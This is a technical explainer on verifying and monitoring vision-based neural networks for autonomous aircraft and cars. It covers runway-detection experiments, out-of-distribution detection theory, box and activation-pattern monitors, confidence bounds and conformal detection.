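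A picture with two pixels is enough to show how this approach can fail. Suppose one pixel shows asphalt with a brightness of 0.2 and the other shows paint with a brightness of 0.8. The generator models changes in light by adding the same amount, between −0.1 and 0.1, to both. The network reports a line if the paint is more than 0.3 brighter than the asphalt. The difference is 0.6 in every generated picture, twice the threshold, so the network provably finds the line in all of them.

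Now fog mixes both pixels with a light grey of 0.7. If the grey makes up 60% of the mixture, the asphalt rises to 0.50 and the paint falls to 0.74. The difference is only 0.24, and the network misses the line. The generator cannot produce this picture at any setting, so the proof still holds even though the aircraft loses its guidance.

The engineers could add the share of grey, t, as another parameter. The difference then becomes 0.6 × (1 − t), and the property holds if t is below 0.5. This is useful because it gives the operator a limit that might be translated into visibility. But real fog hides distant paint more than nearby paint, whereas the formula fades both equally. Fog also comes in patches and scatters the light of the aircraft's own lamps. Each addition to the model removes one gap, but engineers can add only the effects they have thought of or have examples of.

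The coverage premise also requires the generated picture to correspond to the true state, so it fails if a mechanic has moved the camera or if the generator draws the centre line slightly out of place. In the second case, the verifier would prove that the network's output matches a mistaken picture.

A failed proof can expose some of these faults. Wu and colleagues point out that engineers can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is to blame. They also want people to check the generated shifts. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect.

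### Measuring how much the generator covers

Defenders of the method reply that coverage need not be taken on trust, because engineers can measure it. For each training image o taken at state s, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the distance to the closest picture the generator can produce:

d(o) = min over z of ‖o − G(s, z)‖₂

Recall is the share of images for which d(o) is at most a chosen limit r. The measure detected a serious defect in an alternative generator, which drew the runway only between the centre-line dashes and left the dashes out. For the generator used in the proof, even the worst match had only a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line.

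The training images contain no fog, so recall on them cannot show whether the generator covers it. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

The proof also does not cover images that are merely close to generated ones. If all 128 values change by 0.028, the most that Julian and colleagues allowed, the image moves a distance of 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. With r set to 0.32, the recall measure could count an image as covered even if it is disturbed as strongly as those that drove the aircraft off the runway. To cover such images, a proof would have to hold for f(G(s, z) + e) for every disturbance e up to size r. The team also left this combination to future work, and Julian and colleagues' results suggest that the property might well be false for this network.

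Measuring coverage on new images from operation would be more informative, but the result would have the same statistical limits as a test score, and a finite sample can easily miss rare uncovered images. Video frames are also not independent, so 10,000 frames from one foggy morning are closer to one observation of fog than to 10,000.

Since the measure requires the true position for each image, the engineers could instead run the network on these images and count its errors. The proof covers more than such a test, because it includes all the generated images between the samples and every order in which they might arrive. But the claim about the real runway is now statistical, and its strength depends on the images collected there.

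In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) make this dependence explicit without a generator. They record how often each true state leads to each estimate, and put a range around each frequency to allow for limited data. They prove that any system within these ranges behaves safely with probability at least 1 − β. For a new environment, they collect fresh runs and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its frequencies also lie within the ranges. If β were 0.01 and γ 0.05, the overall probability of a safe run would be at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

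The guarantee weakens as the new environment departs from the old one. In tests on a simulated waypoint-following task and a toy car that has to climb a hill, Peper and colleagues' method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. However, the method needs runs from the new environment with the true states recorded, and the calculation takes place before deployment. If engineers collect their data in clear weather and fog arrives later, γ still describes the clear weather.

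## What counts as an anomaly at runtime

Only a runtime monitor can react to fog that arrives after the engineers have finished their proof. To build one, they must first decide which images it should reject. "Abnormal" could mean that the aircraft is outside the conditions it was designed for, that the image looks unlike the training images, or that the network is about to give a wrong answer. These often occur together, but a monitor that detects one can be poor at detecting the others.

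### Three boundaries

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) separates these meanings using a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design a component. The term comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency now applies it to machine learning as well. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues declare four conditions:

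- The runway has distinctive painted markings.
- The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
- Nothing hides any part of the runway.
- It is clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The landing cone is a set of ranges for six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away (about 150 m to 5.6 km) and bank by no more than 10 degrees.

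The training distribution is the source of the training images, and an image is in-distribution if it could have come from the same source. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular network f is right. If Ω(x) is the correct answer for image x, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Two networks trained on the same images will usually have different scopes. The following invented images show how the three boundaries can separate:

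| Runway image | Inside the ODD | In-distribution | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, runway between green fields, like many training images | yes | yes | yes |
| Almost the same view, but the network marks the parallel taxiway | yes | yes | no |
| Clear day, runway in a red desert that no training image resembles | yes | no | yes |
| Clear day, cleared runway between snowfields, which the network misses | yes | no | no |
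| Thick fog, in which the network finds nothing | no | no | no |

A network can also give correct outputs outside the ODD, for instance when the aircraft is slightly too far away. Dario and colleagues leave this case out of their diagram because nobody should be using the network there. They also draw the training distribution inside the ODD. To achieve this, they removed the training images that were outside the landing cone, which left 64% of the original 12,212.

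An aircraft can check many of the conditions that define the ODD with ordinary sensors. The edge of the training distribution is vague, so engineers must choose where to draw it. The model scope has an exact definition, but checking whether an image lies inside it requires the correct answer, which is not available in flight.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Much of the research on monitors has focused on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target because a monitor is meant to stop the network's errors.

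Guérin and colleagues object that "out of distribution" is a vague target for detection. They brightened small colour photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Somebody has to decide at which step the photographs become out of distribution, and the network still classifies most of them correctly after the first step. They conclude that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution.

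Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, a perfect OOD detector would still raise a false alarm on the desert runway and miss the error in the familiar view where the network marks the taxiway.

To see how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using their knowledge of which collection each image came from. They tested two networks on every pairing of three familiar collections with nine unfamiliar ones, for 54 tests in total. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the detector never rejected a correct answer, because the network could not classify those objects correctly. But in the median test it caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked versions of familiar ones, the detector caught a smaller share of the errors and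 also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% depends heavily on how many images of new objects the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 630 of 10,000 familiar images and on every image of a new object. If the test also has 10,000 images of new objects, a perfect detector of new objects catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%. New objects are probably much rarer on an approach to a runway than in these tests, so the share of errors caught could be far lower.

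Guérin and colleagues want researchers to keep existing detectors but score them by how many of the network's errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject. This can change which detector looks best. Of the six they compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from its scores at detecting unfamiliar images.

### The case for rejecting everything unfamiliar

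A cautious engineer might still prefer to reject every unfamiliar image. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, some researchers argue that the system should reject images whose appearance has changed, because such changes usually make it much less accurate.

Engineers know how accurate a network is only under conditions in which they have tested it. Even if it finds the runway in the red desert, nobody had good grounds for relying on it. Likewise, engineers cannot measure how many errors a monitor catches in conditions for which they have no labelled images.

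How much harm this precaution does depends on how often unfamiliar images arrive and what the fallback is. An aircraft that breaks off its approach loses time and fuel, whereas a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of an unusual lorry may cause a collision. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that for mild changes, such as a noisy image, users often want the network to keep working, not merely to raise an alarm. These aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to give low-confidence outputs on a collection of unrelated images, it became better at detecting most new kinds of objects, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

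Guérin and colleagues make a strong case that engineers should score monitors by the network's errors whenever they have labelled images. The precautionary argument is strongest when no labelled images are available.

### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario and colleagues tested both approaches on the same network. They used synthetic images, made with Google Earth Studio, from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. After removing images outside the landing cone, they had 6,410 training images of 22 runways and 1,458 validation images of five others. They kept all the images of a runway in the same set because images of the same runway are so similar that splitting them would have made validation too easy.

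The network is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector that draws a box around each runway it finds. Dario and colleagues count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a fifth of its width fails, because 0.8/1.2 is about 67%. If the network misses the runway or draws a wrong box, the whole image counts as an error.

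The three monitors work one after another:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. It cannot check the weather, because the dataset does not record it.
- The distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
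- The scope monitor runs after the network and checks internal values that the network computed for each box it drew.

The scope monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box. Suppose the network computes two values for each detection, and three correct detections during training produced (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6). The smallest rectangle around these points runs from 2 to 4 for the first value and from 5 to 7 for the second. The monitor accepts a new detection at (3.5, 5.5) and rejects one at (8, 2). The real monitor divides the training detections into groups and draws a box around each group.

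The example leaves out detections that were wrong during training, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. If it included a wrong detection at (9, 1), the rectangle would stretch to cover (8, 2). In their tests, leaving out such cases raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues score each monitor with three numbers, each a share of all the images:

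- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, since the monitor either rejects or accepts each error.

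*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduces these measures in a more general form. It scores how safe the rest of a journey is after each output, and how much of its mission the vehicle completes. The safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it. The residual hazard is the safety that perfect perception would give minus the safety with the monitor. The two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, because the safety with the monitor cancels out.

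In the general version, the safety gain can be negative, for example if false alarms cause dangerous braking. Dario and colleagues' version cannot capture this harm because it counts images one at a time and treats every rejection as safe. It also treats every error as equally dangerous. Engineers can get closer to the general version by running the same simulated journeys with and without the monitor, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes.

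### Results on ordinary images

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. Some of these images were outside the landing cone.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| ODD and distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
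| ODD and scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Distribution and scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Together, the monitors caught nearly half of these errors and reduced the hazard to 0.105. They also rejected almost 690 images that the network had handled correctly, or 31.1% of all images.

The three monitors did not do much better than chance. They rejected 40.8% of all images and achieved a safety gain of 0.097, while rejecting the same number at random would have given about 0.082. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The scope monitor was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would at the same rate.

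The network was right on 78% of the images the ODD monitor rejected, about the same as its overall accuracy of 80%, so the monitor did little better than chance at finding errors. However, the monitor's job is to keep the system within its declared conditions, and rejecting images outside the landing cone arguably should not count as a loss of availability.

Dario and colleagues note that the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But three monitors that caught the same shares of errors independently of one another would have a combined gain of about 0.102. The result shows that the monitors do not all catch the same errors, but not that each mainly catches a different kind.

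### Results on corrupted images

For a second test, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the 2,212 images, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption, even though fog breaks the fourth condition of the ODD. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors, each used alone.

| Corruption | Hazard without a monitor | Distribution monitor: hazard left | Distribution monitor: cost | Scope monitor: hazard left | Scope monitor: cost |
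|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, weakest | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Fog, strongest | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Brightness, strongest | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), the distribution monitor leaves no hazard. But its safety gain of 0.816 and its cost of 0.184 add up to 1, which means it rejects every image. It does the same in four other conditions out of 15. This may be the right response to a failing camera, but the aircraft then has to land without the network.

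The scope monitor leaves a hazard of 0.769 out of 0.816. It rejects about 46% of the network's correct answers and only 6% of its wrong ones, so an alarm here indicates that the network is more likely to be right. This is probably because the monitor checks only the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to check when noise keeps the network from finding the runway. Dario and colleagues explain more generally that such monitors depend on the network's own calculations, which the corruption also disturbs. This supports the case for examining the image itself as well.

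In the strongest fog, the network still handles 71% of images correctly, but the distribution monitor rejects 95% of all images. The precaution therefore rejects many images that the network handles correctly. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. That argument is more convincing for a broken sensor than for fog at an airport where fog is common.

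The distribution monitor can also miss a serious change. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the monitor rejects only 19.4% of the blurred images, barely more than the 19.1% of uncorrupted images it rejects. The blur apparently has little effect on the four properties the monitor measures.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. The distribution monitor is deliberately simple and checks its four properties separately, so it would accept an unusual combination of ordinary values. A better monitor might reject fewer good images. The experiment also used only synthetic images, with software-generated fog and noise, and judged each image alone, while a real aircraft would have video. *LARD 2.0* (2026) adds airports with several runways and images from several simulators and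 virtual globes, which should make later tests more varied.

### How well stronger detectors perform

More elaborate detectors use hundreds of internal values or the network's own confidence. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that counts how many of the monitored neurons fall outside their usual ranges on a new image. The ranges were recorded on 500 street images. Engineers have to choose how many out-of-range neurons to allow, because even familiar images usually produce some. If 100 independent neurons each stay in range 95% of the time, all of them do so on only 0.6% of familiar images.

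Researchers often compare detectors by setting the threshold so that they accept 95% of familiar images, then measuring how many unfamiliar ones they accept by mistake. Even at this setting, a detector that checks ten images a second wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images, which is about one false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for every unfamiliar image.

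Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors at this setting on a strong classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They report the best detector for each collection of unfamiliar images. The best one wrongly accepted 1.2% of the images in a collection of plants, 48.2% in the hardest of the older collections, and 65.0% in their new collection. Even these figures are optimistic, because an engineer would have to choose a detector before knowing what images it would face.

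The new collection consists of 655 photographs that had been in the standard test set under wrong labels, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. They are harder to detect partly because they closely resemble familiar classes. Other detectors in the study compare an image with written class names. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these detectors names of similar-looking objects suggested by a language model, the best one still accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images. When they supplied the correct names, the figure fell to 6.0%. The detector could tell the objects apart when given their names, but nobody can list in advance everything that might appear at runtime.

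*ICONIC-444* (2026) also measures how many unfamiliar images detectors accept when they have to accept 99% of familiar ones. The detectors did even worse at this stricter setting, which would still mean a false alarm every ten seconds at ten images a second. The paper calls reliable detection an unsolved problem.

Results for object detectors, which are closer to what a car or aircraft needs, are also mixed. One variant of the method in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) wrongly accepted 22.0% of detections on unfamiliar images in one test and 41.1% in another, at the 95% setting. The benchmarks are also questionable. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found people, a familiar class, in the current benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar images. The benchmark's usual scores also cover only the boxes that a network draws, so they leave out unknown objects that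 the network ignores completely, although an ignored object on the road could be the most dangerous case for a car.

The survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks. Monitors that examine the image are good at finding obvious anomalies but less reliable at finding subtle ones. Monitors that use the network's confidence are simple, but networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs when inputs are unfamiliar.

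Li and colleagues explain that better scoring formulas may not solve this, because a network learns only what helps it to separate the classes it trains on. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal values for the two overlapped heavily. When a standard detector compared a dog with a familiar image, it rated the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A runway detector could have the same problem with a straight, wide road if its training images contained few such roads.

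Networks learn more distinctions as they get larger, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a network's internal values for familiar and unfamiliar images, giving it information that no real monitor would have. Even with their largest network, the classifier put more than 5% of image pairs in the wrong order on a difficult test. They also added an "anything else" class to a network's training, but this worked only for objects similar to the examples they had provided.

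Their criticism of confidence scores partly supports Guérin and colleagues. A low score means that the network is unsure which of its known labels is right. Many familiar photographs are ambiguous too, so a low score is poor evidence that an image is unfamiliar. It is more relevant to whether the network is making an error. Confidence scores offer no protection when the network confidently mistakes a road for a runway.

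## What can be guaranteed about an anomaly detector

A detector's measured error rates apply only to the image collections it was tested on. A safety engineer would like a guarantee that also covers images nobody has collected yet. Most of the theory is about detecting unfamiliar images, not the network's errors, so in this section a false alarm means rejecting a familiar image and a miss means accepting an unfamiliar one.

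### Learning from familiar images alone

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any training method is certain to produce a good detector given enough data. In their setting, the method trains on n labelled images from the familiar distribution D_in. In operation, a share α of the images comes from another distribution, D_out. During training, the method has no images from D_out and no information about α.

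Fang and colleagues call a pair of such distributions a domain. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if one method approaches the lowest achievable error rate in all of them as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the domain. For a fixed detector,

error rate = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

which is a straight line in α. Since the training images contain no information about α, the method has to choose a detector without it, and its expected error rate is also a straight line. The lowest achievable error rate may not be.

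Suppose a detector uses a single measurement, which is spread evenly from 0 to 10 for familiar images and from 6 to 16 for unfamiliar ones. The ranges overlap between 6 and 10, where 40% of each kind lie. Let α be the fraction of images that are unfamiliar. The best detector accepts the overlap if α is below ½, with an error rate of 0.4α, and rejects it if α is above ½, with an error rate of 0.4(1 − α). If 90% of the images are unfamiliar, a method that always accepts the overlap has an error rate of 0.36, when 0.04 is possible. More training images cannot fix this. Fang and colleagues use this gap between a method's error rate and the lowest possible one to prove that no method works for every domain.

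Anomalies are rare in practice, so a detector may not need to be good for every α. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines learnability for a known α, which makes some overlapping domains learnable. However, the best detector in the example still misses 40% of the anomalies when α is small, so a low overall error rate does not make it safe.

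Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can fail even when the sets of familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. For detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks, they show that learning is possible in all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital pictures meet this condition because the number of possible pictures is finite, but that number is too large for this to help much. A grey picture of 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. One method that works for a finite number of inputs accepts only exact copies of training images. It never misses an anomaly, but it keeps raising false alarms until the training set contains nearly every familiar picture.

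Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility result is stronger because it holds for every kind of detector, even if the number of training images may depend on the domain. Their proof uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose all anomalies have this excluded value and the familiar inputs are spread over the rest. A finite sample of familiar inputs gives practically no clue to what the excluded value is. A detector that accepts 99% of the numbers has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, but it misses every anomaly for 99% of the possible excluded values.

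For any method, there is provably a domain without overlap in which the method's expected error rate is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of images that are anomalies. If α is 1%, this bound is 0.0099. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.01, so in the worst case training barely improves on it.

These results do not depend on where engineers set the alarm threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar theorems for AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one.

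### When learning becomes possible

Learning becomes possible if engineers can assume more about the images. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for domains without overlap. In the middle column, "yes" means a method can collect images until it has enough, though nobody can calculate beforehand how many it will need.

| Further assumption | Can a method learn? | Can engineers fix the number of images in advance? |
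|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Unfamiliar images are more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones | yes | yes, if the familiar images lie within a region of known size |
| The density of familiar or of unfamiliar images changes smoothly, within known limits | yes | yes, on the same condition |
| Familiar images form a convex set in two or more dimensions | no | no |
| They form a convex set and have a density | yes | no |

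For a known distance τ, the detector accepts every image within τ of a training image and rejects the rest. It cannot miss an anomaly, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

But the number of training images needed can be enormous. Suppose familiar images had 128 pixels that could take any combination of values from 0 to 1, and τ were 0.1 in each pixel. Each training image would cover a fifth of each pixel's range, so covering every possible image would take at least 5¹²⁸ training images, or about 10⁸⁹. Real runway images vary far less, but nobody knows how much less. Measuring τ also requires unfamiliar images.

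Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the required gap may exist between a network's internal values even if there is none between pixels. Whether it does depends on the network, as the overlap between dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment shows.

A set is convex if every blend of two members is also a member. Convex sets describe photographs poorly, because blending two pictures of a runway taken from different positions gives a picture with two faint centre lines.

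Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work in all situations. If engineers know that the familiar images come from one of a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable if and only if a single detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar images and on every permitted kind of anomaly at once. To check this condition, engineers have to specify which anomalies are permitted.

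### High density for foreign images

An older idea, dating back at least to Bishop (1994), is to train a model of the density p(x) of familiar images and reject any image with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a network that computes a density for any image, on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers.

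A Glow model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new photographs from the collection it was trained on. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per colour value and the new photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in each picture, the difference amounts to a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. Two other types of model failed in the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher density than house numbers.

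Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect partly by how much the images vary. Suppose a model treats an image's 1,000 pixels as independent, each normally distributed around a brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A uniform grey image then has the highest density, although the model would practically never generate one. Unfamiliar images with half the standard deviation are closer to this grey image than familiar ones, so the model assigns them a density about 10¹⁶³ times as high.

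One possible remedy is to reject images whose density is unusually high or low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests groups of images this way. This would catch the low-contrast pictures in the example, but not a chessboard pattern with brightnesses of 0.3 and 0.7. Every pixel in that pattern is exactly one standard deviation from the average, so its density is typical. The paper reports a similar failure for a Glow model trained on faces, which gave unfamiliar photographs such typical densities that the test could not reliably reject them without also rejecting familiar faces.

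Researchers disagree about the cause of this failure. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider it implausible that the relevant anomalies lie where the true density of familiar images is high, and argue that a very small error in the estimated density is enough to cause the failure even without such overlap. This can happen because training rewards a high density on familiar images and doesn't check the model on other images. If foreign images occupy a tiny region, the model can give them a very high density without assigning them much total probability.

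If Zhang and colleagues are right, better density models could help, but a good fit to familiar images would not be evidence that the density is right for other images. Researchers who want a guarantee therefore usually prove a narrower claim than "this monitor detects anomalies".

### Activation patterns and boxes

A monitor can be guaranteed to accept every image in its training set. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe an early monitor of this kind, which Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed in 2018. It records which neurons in a layer are on or off for each training image, and raises an alarm if a new image produces a pattern it has not recorded. Engineers can make it more tolerant by letting it accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in only a few neurons. It uses a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure, to check each pattern quickly, in time proportional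 to the number of neurons.

Box monitors, such as the scope monitor in the runway experiment, store the range of each neuron instead. If vᵢ(x) is the value of neuron i for image x, the monitor accepts a new image only if, for every i,

min vᵢ − δ ≤ vᵢ(x) ≤ max vᵢ + δ

where the minimum and maximum are over the training images and δ is a small margin. Two groups published this idea independently at about the same time. One was Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, who developed Outside-the-Box, and the other was the group that worked on Audi's network.

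Suppose two neurons produce the values (1, 6), (2, 7) and (2, 5) for training images taken in sunshine, and (7, 1) and (8, 2) for images taken under cloud. With δ = 0, a single box runs from 1 to 8 for one neuron and from 1 to 7 for the other. An engineer could also draw a separate box around each group, or record on-off patterns with a threshold of 3.5. The following invented images give different results:

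| New image | Neuron values | One box | Two boxes | On-off patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway through a smeared lens | (9, 3) | alarm | alarm | accepted |
| Road that resembles a runway | (5, 4) | accepted | alarm | alarm |
| Ordinary runway in sunshine | (3, 6) | accepted | alarm | accepted |
| Fuel truck on the centre line | (1.5, 6) | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The single box misses the road because it includes the empty space between the two groups. Two boxes catch the road but also raise a false alarm on an ordinary runway. All three monitors miss the truck because its values are close to those of the sunny runways. A tighter box would catch the truck only if it also excluded some of those runways.

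The guarantee covers only the training images. It does not limit how many new images of familiar kinds the monitor rejects or how many anomalies it accepts. Both numbers depend on which layer the monitor uses, and Cheng and colleagues note that many of these methods give no rule for choosing one. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, Yatbaz and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier layers were better than the last ones for detecting objects that a lidar-based network had missed.

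### Monitors that tolerate small changes

In practice, tiny changes in the light can push a familiar image out of the region these monitors store. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images.

His solution is to store a range of values for each monitored neuron, instead of a single value, for every training image. Bound propagation gives the lowest and highest value that the neuron can take if every pixel changes by at most Δ. The box must contain all these ranges. For example, take the neuron max(0, 3a − b) and a training image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. An ordinary box monitor stores 0.7. With Δ = 0.02, the value can be anywhere between 3 × 0.48 − 0.82 = 0.62 and 3 × 0.52 − 0.78 = 0.78, so the robust monitor stores this range.

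When a monitor uses on-off patterns, a neuron that could be either on or off counts as "don't care", and the monitor accepts both states. Twenty such neurons allow about a million patterns, which a binary decision diagram can store without listing each one.

Cheng proves that the monitor never raises an alarm for an image within Δ of a training image. This guarantee covers infinitely many images, all in small neighbourhoods like those used for local robustness. Geng and colleagues found that such neighbourhoods contained none of the test digits. Cheng's method can also apply Δ to an earlier layer's internal values instead of the pixels. The guarantee may then cover more of the images a vehicle will encounter, but it is harder to translate into a statement about light or weather.

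On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images a second, false alarms would fall from about 220 an hour to 45. The robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary, and the detection rates apply only to those scenes.

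Cheng's theorem does not guarantee that a monitor will still detect anomalies after its stored region is widened. Interval bounds are often wider than necessary, and the extra space can let in anomalies. A monitor that accepted every image would satisfy the theorem. In practice, Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly raised any warnings.

### A ceiling on confidence near foreign images

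Proofs can also cover unfamiliar images if engineers have examples of them. These proofs are useful because a classifier can label unfamiliar images with high confidence. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with more than 95% confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues published a method in 2020 that proves an upper limit on this confidence. The engineer chooses a foreign image z and a distance ε, and a verifier bounds the network's scores for every image within ε of z. Classifiers usually convert the scores f₁, …, f_K for K classes into confidences with the softmax function:

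confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

If no score can exceed any other by more than d, then no confidence can exceed

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵈ)

With ten classes, the upper limit on confidence is 23% for d = 1 and 94% for d = 5. If the monitor rejects every image with a confidence below 50%, a proof of d = 1 guarantees that it raises an alarm for every image in the neighbourhood of z. Bitterwolf and colleagues also used interval bounds during training to lower the limit around many foreign images.

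Meinke and colleagues later added a separate detector to an ordinary classifier. The detector estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, and the system combines it with the classifier's confidence c:

combined confidence = qc + (1 − q)/K

If the verifier proves that q never exceeds 0.05 near a foreign image, the combined confidence there is at most 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 14.5% for ten classes, because c is at most 1. The verifier only has to analyse the detector, so the classifier can be large and accurate.

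Unlike the guarantees for the box and pattern monitors, this guarantee rules out misses, but only in small neighbourhoods of foreign images that the engineers already have. A proof for a photograph of a fuel truck covers the same photograph with slightly different pixel values. It does not cover a photograph of the truck parked half a metre further on, because the truck's edges would fall on different pixels. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, since a detector that gave q = 0 for every image would satisfy it everywhere.

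### Conformal detection

Conformal detection limits the false-alarm rate on new familiar images. It works with any score that is meant to be higher for stranger images, such as the distance from the nearest box. Engineers set aside n familiar calibration images that they did not use for training, and compute their scores. For a new image with score s, they calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

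and raise an alarm if p is at or below a chosen threshold.

With 99 calibration images and a threshold of 5%, the detector raises an alarm if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the new image's score, which puts the new score among the top five of 100. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. The precise condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 images would not change their joint probability.

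An anomaly detector's scores can have any distribution, but the common rule of rejecting values more than three standard deviations from the average gives a false alarm rate of 0.3% only if the values are normally distributed. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a safer alternative because it holds for every distribution. However, at three standard deviations it only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 11%, and guaranteeing 0.3% would require a threshold of about 18 standard deviations.

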